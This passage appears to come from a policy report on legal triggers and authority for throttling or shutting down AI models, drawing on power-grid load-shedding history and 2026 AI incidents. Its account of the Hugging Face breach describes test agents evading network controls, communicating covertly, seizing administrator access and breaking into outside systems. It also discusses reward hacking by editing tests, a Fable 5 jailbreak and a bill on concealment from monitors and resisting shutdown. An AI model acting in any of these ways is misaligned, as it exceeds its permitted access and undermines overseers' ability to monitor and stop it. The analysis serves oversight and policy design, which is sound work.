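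Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the federal government a separate power for longer emergencies. The Secretary of Energy can order companies to generate or deliver electricity during a war or an emergency such as a shortage, which mostly adds supply instead of cutting demand. An order that conflicts with environmental law expires after at most 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it. In May 2025 the Energy Department used this power to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open just before its planned closure, then renewed the order repeatedly. A time limit may do little to constrain officials if they can easily renew the order.

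A narrower power, in section 215A, covers attacks on the grid and severe solar storms. The Secretary can issue orders under it only after the president declares a grid security emergency, and the orders last up to 15 days unless the president authorises an extension.

### Ohio, August 2003: authority that nobody used

The largest blackout in North American history began in northern Ohio on August 14, 2003. A US-Canadian task force found that the alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy failed soon after 2 pm, so its operators did not notice that their grid was in trouble. Between 3:05 and 3:41 pm, three major power lines sagged into trees and shut off. The remaining lines carried more and more current until another major line failed shortly before 4:06 pm. Within about seven minutes, the failure had spread through much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario.

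About 50 million people lost power, and demand fell by 61,800 megawatts. The task force concluded that operators could have prevented the wider collapse by shedding about 1,500 megawatts, roughly a fortieth of that amount, around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed.

FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to shed load but did not know they needed to, and the company had no automatic scheme in the area to do it for them. Relays elsewhere later disconnected thousands of megawatts, but by then the grid was breaking into pieces, many of which had too little generation.

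The task force also worried that operators would hesitate to black out their own customers. It recommended protection from lawsuits and retaliation for anyone who sheds load under approved guidelines. Compliance with NERC's standards was voluntary until Congress made them enforceable in 2005.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019: a scheme that worked and still stopped the trains

Lightning struck a power line north of London at 4:52 pm on August 9, 2019. The grid cleared the fault normally, but the Hornsea offshore wind farm, part of the Little Barford gas plant and many small local generators disconnected almost at once. More of Little Barford then disconnected too. The system operator and the regulator, Ofgem, later put the total loss at nearly 1,900 megawatts. The operator held about 1,000 megawatts of backup, enough to cover the loss of the largest single source.

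When the frequency fell from 50 hertz to 48.8, the first step of automatic shedding disconnected about 1.1 million customers. This cut demand by about a gigawatt to protect a grid carrying almost thirty times as much. The frequency returned to normal within about five minutes, and everyone had power again within 45 minutes.

But the relays disconnected whole areas and could not spare individual customers such as Newcastle Airport, which lost its supply. The worst disruption came from about 60 trains on routes around London that had not lost power. Their own protective settings shut them down when the frequency dropped below 49 hertz, and many could not move again until a technician reached them. Passengers were stuck for hours, although the grid had recovered within minutes.

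Ofgem also found that UK Power Networks, a local distribution company, had started reconnecting customers before the system operator cleared it. The company paid £1.5 million. Reconnecting early could have pulled the frequency down again, so controlling reconnection is almost as important as controlling the cut itself.

### Texas, February 2021: a rotation with nothing left to rotate

Texas came close to losing its whole grid in the early hours of February 15, 2021. Extreme cold had frozen equipment at power stations and gas wells while people turned up their heating. The grid operator, ERCOT, declared a level 3 alert at 1:20 am and began ordering utilities to disconnect customers, but power stations kept failing faster than the utilities could do so.

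The frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds, according to the joint inquiry by FERC, NERC and its regional bodies. Power stations could have started disconnecting themselves after nine minutes below that level. The frequency fell to 59.302 hertz, just above the 59.3 hertz that would have triggered the first automatic relays. Newer relays, which act after 90 seconds at 59.5 hertz, would have disconnected customers during that period. Operators saved the grid by ordering increasingly large manual cuts, which peaked at 20,000 megawatts.

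The cuts lasted almost three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days, and state health officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm. The planned rotation failed because the order was so large that many utilities had to switch off nearly every circuit that did not serve critical users or belong to the automatic scheme. They had no other customers to cut off in turn.

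Some of the cuts also made the shortage worse. Gas wells and processing plants need electricity to send fuel to power stations, but most of the facilities the inquiry surveyed had not been identified as critical by utilities. When those facilities lost power, gas-fired stations received less fuel. Some gas companies had enrolled in ERCOT's paid programmes for reducing demand in emergencies, so those programmes could also reduce the fuel supply to power stations.

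A better list would have avoided part of the emergency but not prevented it, because freezing equipment was the larger cause of the gas shortfall. As a result of the inquiry, FERC approved a new version of the emergency standard in February 2024, according to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News*. It requires operators to identify critical gas facilities and consider them when planning cuts.

Texas also plans its grid to keep emergency cuts within what utilities can safely rotate. Under the Texas Administrative Code, the largest expected cut should not exceed that amount, and an outage caused by a shortage should last less than 12 hours. The code allows a 1 percent chance of exceeding either limit. ERCOT must calculate the safe maximum each year and explain its method.

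### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025: the wrong remedy

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 began with voltage that was too high, not with a shortage of power. Voltage is the electrical pressure on the lines, and operators must control it separately from frequency. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel, which blamed a combination of oscillations, poor voltage control, rapid reductions in output and generators disconnecting in Spain.

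The first power stations disconnected at 12:32 pm. Others followed as the voltage rose, and each loss removed equipment that could have helped hold the voltage down. The frequency began to fall only near the end. Modern Power Systems dates the fall to 12:33:19, when the relays started to disconnect customers in both countries as designed. Two seconds later, the lines linking Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

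Load shedding could not stop this collapse. Disconnecting customers brings demand closer to supply, but it also leaves the lines lightly loaded, which tends to raise their voltage further. The relays worked correctly, but they measured only one quantity, and the original fault had already spread by the time that quantity changed.

Spain and Portugal lost all of their demand, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, according to Digital Substation. The cascade took about 90 seconds. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

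### Rules for switching off data centres

A large AI data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and grid operators now want to be able to cut its supply before they cut anyone's heating. Texas acted first with Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025. Utility Dive reported that the law requires large non-critical users to accept cuts when operators shed firm load. The law also created a voluntary programme in which users of 75 megawatts or more can reduce demand or switch to backup generators at a utility's request.

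Mandatory cuts depend on equipment as well as orders, so Texas law combines the power to order cuts with something like a duty to be able to carry them out. Under the Texas Utilities Code's *Large Load Demand Management Service*, the grid operator ERCOT must ensure that utilities have protocols for cutting large customers' demand. ERCOT has also been building a system to send these instructions directly to particular groups of large users.

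A case in July 2026 tested how far the state could go. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes an application to connect a planned 260-megawatt AI data centre beside an existing wind farm of about the same capacity. The data centre would draw the wind farm's power before it reached the public grid. ERCOT wanted the data centre to be able to shut off completely within 30 minutes in an emergency, without compensation.

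The developers objected that a neighbouring data centre at the same wind farm already had the same duty. Together the two would have to give up 525.5 megawatts, about twice what the wind farm could produce. The Public Utility Commission of Texas sided with ERCOT. If only one data centre shut off, the other could absorb the wind farm's output, and the grid would gain nothing from the cut.

The developers also argued that such rapid shutdowns could damage servers and destroy data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk the developers had accepted in return for a faster connection, but it asked ERCOT to give 60 minutes' notice when practicable and required a review of the conditions after three to five years. If necessary, ERCOT can have the data centre physically disconnected at the circuit breaker, Utility Dive reported.

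National rules are less advanced. In May 2026, NERC issued an industry alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), calling for urgent action after it found that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for large computing users. But the seven actions it called essential are not legally binding and carry no penalties, as Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) points out. In July, FERC ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year.

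Six days after that order, data centres in the territory of the Virginia utility Dominion abruptly cut their demand by about 3.8 gigawatts. Meier (2026) says in *NERC Computational Load Update* that the grid had cleared the triggering fault as expected. Data centres often switch to their own backup power when the voltage dips, and when many do so together, the grid suddenly has too much generation. A protective setting that is sensible for one building can therefore cause a large, unnecessary drop in demand when hundreds of buildings share it.

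The draft standards that Meier describes would require data-centre owners to follow operating instructions and keep a working line of communication with grid operators. Technical rules for staying connected through a disturbance would come later. The first set of standards would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026).

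NERC first proposed a threshold of 20 megawatts. In *NERC Computational Load Standards*, Brinckman (2026) compares the alternatives using a forecast that US data-centre demand will reach 79,502 megawatts by the end of 2027. A threshold of 50 megawatts would cover 86 percent of that demand, and Texas's threshold of 75 megawatts would cover 80 percent. Lawmakers choosing a size threshold for AI models rarely have such a direct estimate of how much each option would leave out.

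According to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, NERC and PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, each sent separate proposals to FERC in November. Brinckman expected FERC to approve NERC's standards in early 2027.

These rules already let a grid operator in Texas switch off AI computing at short notice, but only to protect the electricity supply. They also apply to sites rather than models, so an AI company could move its inference from a disconnected site to another one, and customers might notice only slower answers. To stop a particular model, an authority would need to act on every site that runs it.

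### What carries over to an AI law

A grid operator that is short 100 megawatts can fix the shortage by disconnecting any 100 megawatts of demand. Equal cuts would also suit an AI problem of sheer volume, but most AI emergencies would call for steps aimed at particular accounts, functions or tasks. If a model's agents were breaking into outside networks, for example, suspending a random tenth of its users would leave most of the intrusions running.

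Frequency is an excellent trigger for cutting demand because it measures the shortage itself and is almost the same at every relay. But it gave no useful warning in Spain, where the fault was not a shortage. An AI law should therefore pair each trigger with a measure that reduces the danger that trigger detects. For instance, stopping inference on a company's servers does not prevent someone from running weights they have already stolen.

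Grid law lets operators cut demand immediately and leaves the review until afterwards. An AI law could likewise let a company's engineers throttle a model without waiting for an official, and protect them if they acted reasonably on what turned out to be a false alarm. Such authority is of little use if the people who hold it can't see what is happening, as in Ohio before the 2003 blackout, when the grid operators' alarm system had failed without their knowing.

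The list of protected users should start with those who help end the emergency. In Texas, these were gas suppliers. In an AI incident, they might be the security teams repairing the flaws the model exploits, some of whom lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026. The list also has to stay short, because an attacker could take over any exempt account.

Grids can tolerate a fairly sensitive automatic trigger because the first step cuts only about 5 percent of demand and operators can often restore it within the hour. The 2019 cut in Britain did little harm to the public compared with a national blackout. Like trading halts, the grid example supports acting on limited evidence only where the first restriction is brief and narrow.

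## Choosing the trigger

A law can define the trigger for a throttling or suspension power in three ways. It can set a measured threshold, as US stock exchanges do with a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500. It can describe an event and allow action once someone finds that the event has happened. Or it can let an official act on a judgement that a model is dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act relies on a defined event, a "covered incident". The FRONTIER Act and the EU's AI Act rely mostly on judgement, because an official has to decide whether a risk is imminent and catastrophic, or serious and systemic.

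A threshold is quick to apply and hard to misuse, since anyone can check the number, but it misses every danger the number doesn't reflect. A defined event lets companies know in advance what will trigger the power, but someone first has to establish that the event happened. Judgement works best for dangers nobody foresaw, but companies can't predict how an official will use it. Small Wars Journal (2026), summarising Rozenshtein's article on the June order, wrote that the US had used a kill switch "without a doctrine for when that's justified". Four months later, Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, found that the bills lawmakers were proposing still didn't settle when using one is justified.

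In a hypothetical case, a company hosts a frontier model with 100 million weekly users and 50,000 business customers, 400 of which run critical services such as hospitals. The company and the authority receive reports that agents in 30 customer accounts have entered outside networks without permission. Nobody knows yet whether the customers told the agents to do it, attackers took over the accounts, or the agents acted unprompted.

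### Why AI has no equivalent of a share index

Grid frequency measures a single shortage, but the danger from an AI model depends on several factors that can change independently: what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, who is using it and which systems its agents can reach. In the invented case, the model has become more dangerous because of activity in 30 accounts, although its weights are the same as a week earlier and its test results would probably be the same too.

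An average across the whole service would also hide the problem, because 30 accounts are only 0.06 percent of the company's business customers.

To decide what to stop, an authority needs more than a measure of danger, even a perfect one. Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that a company can block a malicious customer by network address or by withdrawing access, while an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once. They argue that before issuing an order, officials need to know the source of the incident, the least disruptive measure that would end it, and who controls that measure.

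### Five possible signals

| Signal | Speed | Reliability | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident and near-miss reports | Hours to weeks, depending on the deadline | Depends on what staff notice and pass on | Developer |
| Abuse rates | Minutes | Poor across companies; better for sudden changes within one service | Developer, or the cloud company running the model |
| Evaluation results | Usually days or weeks | Good on what a model can do, weak on what it is doing now | Developer and outside testers |
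| Evidence of unauthorised access | Hours to days | High once both sides' records match | Split between the victim and the developer |
| Confirmed harm | Days to months | High, though the cause may be disputed | Victims and investigators |

Abuse rates look most like a market index, because a company's classifiers count suspicious requests continuously. But the count depends on how the company sets the classifiers. Anthropic blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the harmful ones, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin would tend to raise the number of blocked requests even if users behaved no differently. A legal limit on blocked requests would therefore penalise companies for tightening their safeguards and reward them for loosening them. A sudden jump in one kind of request, with the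 classifier unchanged, would be more informative.

Evaluation results depend heavily on how the test is set up. In one hacking test, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to break into computer infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A legal threshold would have to specify which version of the test counts. Test results also rarely change overnight, so they suit release decisions better than emergency stops. A newly discovered jailbreak is an exception, since it can show within hours that a safeguard is weaker than it seemed.

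Confirmed harm is the most reliable signal for triggering intervention, but it is the least useful for prevention. If the law required confirmed harm, some emergencies would cause damage before authorities could intervene.

Reports of incidents and near misses can come earlier, and several lawmakers want more of them. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*. In California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Newsom asked for advice on widening the state's definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, which would expand reporting. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI also called for mandatory reports, saying that voluntary ones had proved insufficient.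 The main test of these signals so far is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which staff saw several warnings before any outside company was harmed.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said it ran the test without the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking, to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to write working attacks inside an isolated environment. Some looked for the answers instead, and inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

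The later technical report from OpenAI gives the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team notices agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that they need not stop the test |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have gained administrator control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
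| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet through a different flaw |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| July 19 | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the research model mainly responsible |
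| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same model family, which it had found after shutting down the others |

The agents ran code on 41 of the systems that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from that weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

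OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The strongest was the discovery on July 5, because by then staff knew that agents had taken control of a system without permission. However, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how much the agents were communicating. The June 27 alert is harder to judge, because fairly assessing the decision to continue would require knowing how many similar alerts were false alarms.

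Reporting deadlines measured in weeks would not have helped. If the AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day reporting period had started on July 5, the report would have been due on July 20, a week after the breach ended.

The source of the unauthorised access also took time to identify, because each company held only part of the evidence. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion but not whose model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the name of an internal OpenAI server. Once the companies compared records, they connected the two investigations within a day. A law could require companies to compare records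 as soon as a victim reports an intrusion.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act counts as an incident

The bill before the U.S. Congress lists four kinds of covered incident:

1. sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down;
2. conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
3. concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
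4. a loss-of-control scenario, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

Only the item on deaths and damage has a minimum level of harm, so the item on loss of control could cover some ordinary behaviour. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a faulty program and the agent instead edits the test so that the program passes, the agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. This is a form of reward hacking, or getting credit for a task without doing it properly, which OpenAI says occurs in all current frontier language models. Read literally, the bill would make companies report such episodes within 15 days and let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue orders over them. The orders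 would have to be proportionate, but officials would still have to find the serious reports among many trivial ones.

The bill is also too strict about timing. It tells the Secretary to consider requiring graduated measures for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. Companies would also have to be able to suspend any account or pattern of use that the Secretary identifies as posing such a risk. But the Secretary could order a company to use these controls only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The Secretary could therefore identify a dangerous account that the company is able to suspend, yet have no emergency power to require the suspension. Letting the Secretary also act on credible evidence that an incident is about to occur would close the gap.

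Neither of the two events that did most to prompt this debate clearly meets the definition.

| Part of the definition | Hugging Face breach | Fable 5 jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a shutdown instruction | None reported | None reported |
| 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | No deaths reported, and no public sign of damage on that scale | No |
| Concealment from monitoring | Unclear | No |
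| Loss of control | Probably yes | Probably no |
| Outside structured testing | Disputable | Probably no |

The Hugging Face breach fits the description of loss of control fairly well. The bill's examples include a system changing operational rules or safety restrictions without authorisation, and the agents bypassed network controls and created their own administrator accounts. OpenAI could object that its agents were pursuing the goal it had set them, which was to solve the test.

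The exclusion for testing is the main obstacle. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's live systems were not. But it does not define "other structured testing", and the agents were working on test problems throughout. The research model mainly responsible was unreleased and so outside the bill. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had begun to release that model family in June, so an order might have reached GPT-5.6 Sol.

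The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, which may explain why the exclusion fits the breach so badly. A narrower exclusion could still cover anything that stays inside the test but end once an agent enters a system without the owner's consent.

The Fable 5 jailbreak almost certainly would not qualify as a covered incident. Amazon's researchers were testing the safeguards, and the model did what they asked, so it pursued no goal of its own. Nobody has reported any damage. At most, the jailbreak created a credible risk that someone would later cause a covered incident, which is not enough for an order under the bill.

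Another weakness is that the Secretary's power to act in the invented case could depend on who directed the agents. If they entered the outside networks unprompted, they were out of control and the Secretary could act. If customers or thieves told them to do it, they were following instructions from whoever was operating them, and the incident might not count until the damage reached $100 million. The bill doesn't define "operator", which makes this harder to settle. The Secretary would have to find out who was behind the intrusions before stopping them. A trigger based on what the agents did would avoid this delay.

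### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

After the June dispute, Anthropic proposed four criteria for scoring jailbreaks, and began to develop them into a shared framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other available tools, including weaker models, can already do.
- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack the same technique makes possible.
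- Ease of weaponisation: how much skill and how many attempts it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone else could get hold of the technique.

Anthropic's published findings suggest that the Fable 5 jailbreak would score low on the first two, because other models found the same software flaws and the technique opened up one borderline kind of task. The technique was apparently not circulating publicly, though it had reached Amazon, Anthropic and the government. Anthropic has not published enough about the prompting for outsiders to score how easy the jailbreak was to use.

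These are sensible questions, but they would make a poor numerical trigger. Suppose a law scored each criterion from 1 to 5 and allowed a suspension at a total of 14. A jailbreak that unlocked a very dangerous ability across many kinds of attack, but was hard to use and known only to its discoverer, might score 5, 5, 2 and 1, for a total of 13. A trick that added almost nothing to existing tools, but was famous and usable by anyone, might score 1, 3, 5 and 5, for a total of 14. The law would allow a suspension for the trick but not for the dangerous jailbreak. Multiplying the scores instead would still rank the trick higher, at 75 to the jailbreak's 50.

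Capability gain also depends on what else is available. If three companies release equally dangerous models that are equally easy to misuse, a jailbreak of any one adds little to what the other two already provide, so that model's score would fall even though the public was no safer. An authority would need to compare the model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a given date, and update that baseline on a schedule so that it did not become outdated, as the market thresholds of 1997 did.

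Who does the scoring also matters. Amazon, which found the Fable 5 jailbreak and has a stake in Anthropic, is helping to write the framework. The companies' involvement makes sense because they know the most about jailbreaks, but a regulator would need its own testers to check the scores. The criteria would not have helped in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had switched off the safeguards itself and nobody needed a jailbreak.

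A law could still require an official to answer the four questions in writing before restricting a model because of a jailbreak. In June, that would have forced the government to state how much the reported technique added to what other models could do, which was the central point in dispute.

### Would a published trigger discourage reporting?

Companies would probably delay or avoid reporting incidents if the reports counted towards a suspension. A company that earns $10 billion a year from a model could lose around $190 million in revenue from a week's suspension, while the maximum fine under the AI Kill Switch Act for reporting an incident a week late would be $14 million. The company might delay its report in the hope that the problem would go away. It could also call an incident a test, or avoid investigating an odd alert, because the 15 days for reporting begin only when it "becomes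 aware" of a covered incident.

This could happen even at a company that isn't especially dishonest. OpenAI's staff had no such law to worry about in June, and they still decided that the alert did not justify stopping the test. If a law made taking the alert seriously very damaging to the company, people in the same position would be even more likely to carry on.

The bill's confidentiality rule and its credit for voluntary disclosure give companies some reason to report incidents. But the credit applies only to fines for breaching the Act, and a company can suffer an incident without breaching anything. Reporting the incident promptly would not protect the company from a suspension order.

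Separating the duty to report from the power to suspend is a better remedy than a secret trigger, which would leave companies unsure what could lead to a suspension. The law could require companies to report near misses at a low threshold, and state that the number of reports a company has made is never a reason to restrict its model. Fines for concealment would need to exceed what a company could save by concealing an incident. The authority should also collect evidence from victims and cloud companies, so that developers would expect it to learn of a serious incident even if they didn't report it.

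### How often a good alarm would be wrong

Because real emergencies are rare, even an accurate alarm is wrong most of the times it goes off. Suppose an authority checks each of 20 models once a week, or 1,040 checks a year, and one of those checks coincides with a real emergency. If the alarm catches 99 percent of emergencies and goes off by mistake in 1 percent of the other checks, it will go off about 11 times a year on average, and about 10 of those will be false alarms.

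The 1,039 quiet weeks produce an average of 10.39 false alarms a year, and the emergency adds an average of 0.99 true alarms. The authority therefore gets about 11 alarms a year, and the chance that any given alarm is real is 0.99 ÷ 11.38, or about 8.7 percent.

| Arrangement | False alarms a year | Share of emergencies caught | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm, checked weekly | 10.4 | 99 percent | 8.7 percent |
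| One alarm, checked daily | 73 | 99 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Two independent alarms that must agree, checked weekly | 0.1 | 98 percent | 90 percent |

Checking daily with the same error rates produces more false alarms, because there are more quiet periods in which the alarm can misfire. Requiring two alarms to agree greatly reduces false alarms and misses only slightly more emergencies, but only if the alarms fail for different reasons. Two classifiers built by the same company from similar data could easily make the same mistake in the same week. A victim's record of a break-in and a developer's record of what its agents did are much less likely to be wrong together, because they come from different organisations.

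The rates are assumptions, and no existing AI alarm is known to be this accurate. Emergencies may also be more frequent, and if there were ten a year instead of one, the single weekly alarm would be right about half the time. On the original figures, though, a law that suspended a model at every alarm would interrupt service needlessly about ten times a year. An 8.7 percent chance of a real emergency is a good reason for an official to investigate, and perhaps to pause a few accounts, but a poor reason to cut off 100 million people.

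### A trigger in two parts

These error rates favour a trigger that lets a measured signal set off only narrow, automatic steps and requires a reasoned finding for anything broader. For the invented case, the law might read:

1. When the owner of a computer system reports an unauthorised entry, the provider of a frontier model must compare the report with its own records within two hours. If the time, network address or stolen passwords match the activity of an agent in a customer account or an internal test, the provider must block the agents in that account or test from reaching outside systems for 24 hours, and notify the authority.
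2. The provider must do the same if it finds that an agent has entered one of the provider's own systems without permission.
3. The authority may order a broader restriction only if it finds in writing that:
   - credible evidence shows that the model is causing serious harm or widespread unauthorised access, or is about to;
   - the automatic steps have not contained the danger, or could not; and
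   - the restriction would reduce the danger.
4. An event that began in a test counts in full once an agent has entered a system without its owner's consent.
5. The number of reports a provider has made is not evidence against it.

The measured signal is a match between two sets of records. A competitor could not shut down an account with a false complaint, because the developer's records would not support it. Mistakes would still happen. For example, a company's security department might hire someone to test its defences with an AI agent, and another department might report the test as a break-in. One customer would then lose a day of agent work. If an intruder routed an attack through other people's computers, the records might not match, and the authority would have to rely on the written finding.

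The discovery at OpenAI on July 5 would have triggered the automatic pause under paragraph 2. The pause alone might have achieved little, since OpenAI stopped its hacking tests for longer than 24 hours and the agents still got out the day after testing resumed. The notice to the authority would have mattered more, because an official would have known about the compromised system six days before the break-in at Hugging Face and could have asked whether the agents had another way out.

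The Fable 5 jailbreak would not have triggered the automatic step, because no agent entered anyone's system. The government would have needed a written finding, and on the published evidence it would have struggled to show that serious harm was imminent. A universal jailbreak that gave the public the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 could justify a finding before anyone used it in an attack.

In the invented case, the developer would check the 30 accounts that morning and cut off outside access for the agents in each account where the records matched. It would not first have to establish whether customers, thieves or the agents themselves started the intrusions. The other 49,970 business customers would keep their full service. If agents in more accounts began entering outside networks despite these cutoffs, the authority would have evidence that the narrow steps were failing and could consider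 a broader order.

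## Deciding who gives the order and who reviews it

A trigger determines when someone may restrict a model. The law also has to name who decides to do so and someone else who can overturn that decision. In the hypothetical case, the company can block the agents in 30 accounts by itself. If the intrusions spread and the company wants to keep its service running, someone outside the company must be able to overrule it.

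### Five possible holders of the power

| Holder | Speed | Expertise | Access to evidence | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes | Best on its own model | Its own records, but not the victims' | Loses money by stopping | Customers and shareholders |
| Technical operator, such as a cloud company | Minutes to hours | Strong on networks, weaker on the model | Traffic on its own machines | Often the developer's supplier, investor or rival | Mostly through contracts |
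| Independent regulator | Hours to days | Depends on whom it can hire | Whatever the law lets it demand | Strong, where the constitution allows it | Courts and the legislature |
| Minister or department head | Hours | Borrowed from agencies | Intelligence and company reports | Weak | Voters and the legislature |
| Court | Hours for a temporary order, months for a full ruling | Little | Only what the parties bring | Strong | Appeal to a higher court |

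The developer should always be free to act first, because nobody else can act as quickly or knows the model as well. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) gives four reasons why that might not be enough. The developer may be unwilling to stop the system, the developer may be unable to stop it, the controls may be compromised, or people may not agree in time that the system is out of control. A capable AI system could bring about all four by deceiving or coercing the people in charge.

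A cloud company or data centre can act when the developer can't. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a developer's weights, builds a hacking agent on them and runs it on rented machines. The licence gives the developer no control over the agent, so only the firm or the data centre could stop it. If both refused, the realistic option would be a court order, which takes time. Cutting off the electricity would be unreliable because data centres have backup power. The law should therefore allow orders to whoever controls the machines as well as to the developer.

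### Would companies stop by themselves?

Supporters of a strong public power say that companies can't be relied on to stop their own systems. One of them, quoted in a press release from Ted Lieu's office, points out that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down a system that slips out of human control. In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the campaign group ControlAI adds that a developer that notices a serious fault in a rival's system might need days to reach the right people and persuade them to act, and that a government might need to stop several companies' systems at once.

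The events of 2026 partly support them. OpenAI stopped its research model once it traced the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents, so the main failure there was that OpenAI was slow to recognize its agents' role. Anthropic's dispute with the government in June was over how dangerous a jailbreak was. A public authority is most useful in a dispute like that, but only if its evidence is better than the company's, or at least different.

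CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that mandatory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. The comparison has some force, since an attacker who could forge a shutdown order for a model could cut off every hospital that relies on it. But operators can already cut off customers, so the added risk lies mainly in how officials send orders and how companies check them.

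Klaassen and Frazier object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who gives the order, what it shuts off and when it is justified. Such vagueness also makes misuse easier, because a court can't easily find that an official broke an unwritten rule.

### Political misuse

In August 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over the "supply chain risk" label. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

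The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum that an official wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic can't do this, because it has no access to its models once they are running in the Pentagon's systems, and the government did not dispute that in court. Days before the risk designation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. The government may still appeal (Whitford, 2026, *US judge's forceful rejection of Anthropic risk designation not courts' final word*).

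No shutdown statute existed when this happened, and officials instead used procurement law in February and export law in June. Refusing to pass a shutdown law would therefore not keep politics out of these decisions, and officials would still be using laws that have no rules on evidence, proportion or restarting a model. A vague shutdown law could still make things worse by giving a bad order a firmer legal basis.

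Political influence can also lead an official to spare a friendly company in a real emergency. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, writes that the industry's future structure is hard to predict, but that the industry could end up as a few national champions, which would give officials strong motives to play favourites. A right of appeal doesn't help when an official spares a company, because there is no order to appeal. One partial remedy would be to require officials to report to the legislature whenever they decline to impose a restriction that technical staff have recommended.

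### Why a US regulator cannot be independent of the president

Many earlier proposals gave this job to an independent federal agency. Since 1935, presidents had been able to remove the heads of such agencies only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The 6–3 majority reasoned that the constitution gives executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it, according to Buchalter (2026), also a law firm.

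Wilf-Townsend concludes that the decision rules out an AI regulator protected from the president's whims. The National Law Review reports that on the same day, the Court left a Federal Reserve governor in office, stressing the central bank's unique history. A new AI agency could hardly claim a similar history.

A commentary in Tech Policy Press plays down the change because presidents could always dismiss the head of the Environmental Protection Agency at will, and the agency still does its job. That is reassuring about routine inspections, but a president is likely to take an interest in an emergency order against one famous company.

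*Slaughter* concerns the federal government. A state could still create a commission whose members the governor can't dismiss, if its constitution allows it, and other countries can do the same.

### The procedure in the AI Kill Switch Act

The bill before the U.S. Congress gives the decision to a department head. The procedure runs as follows:

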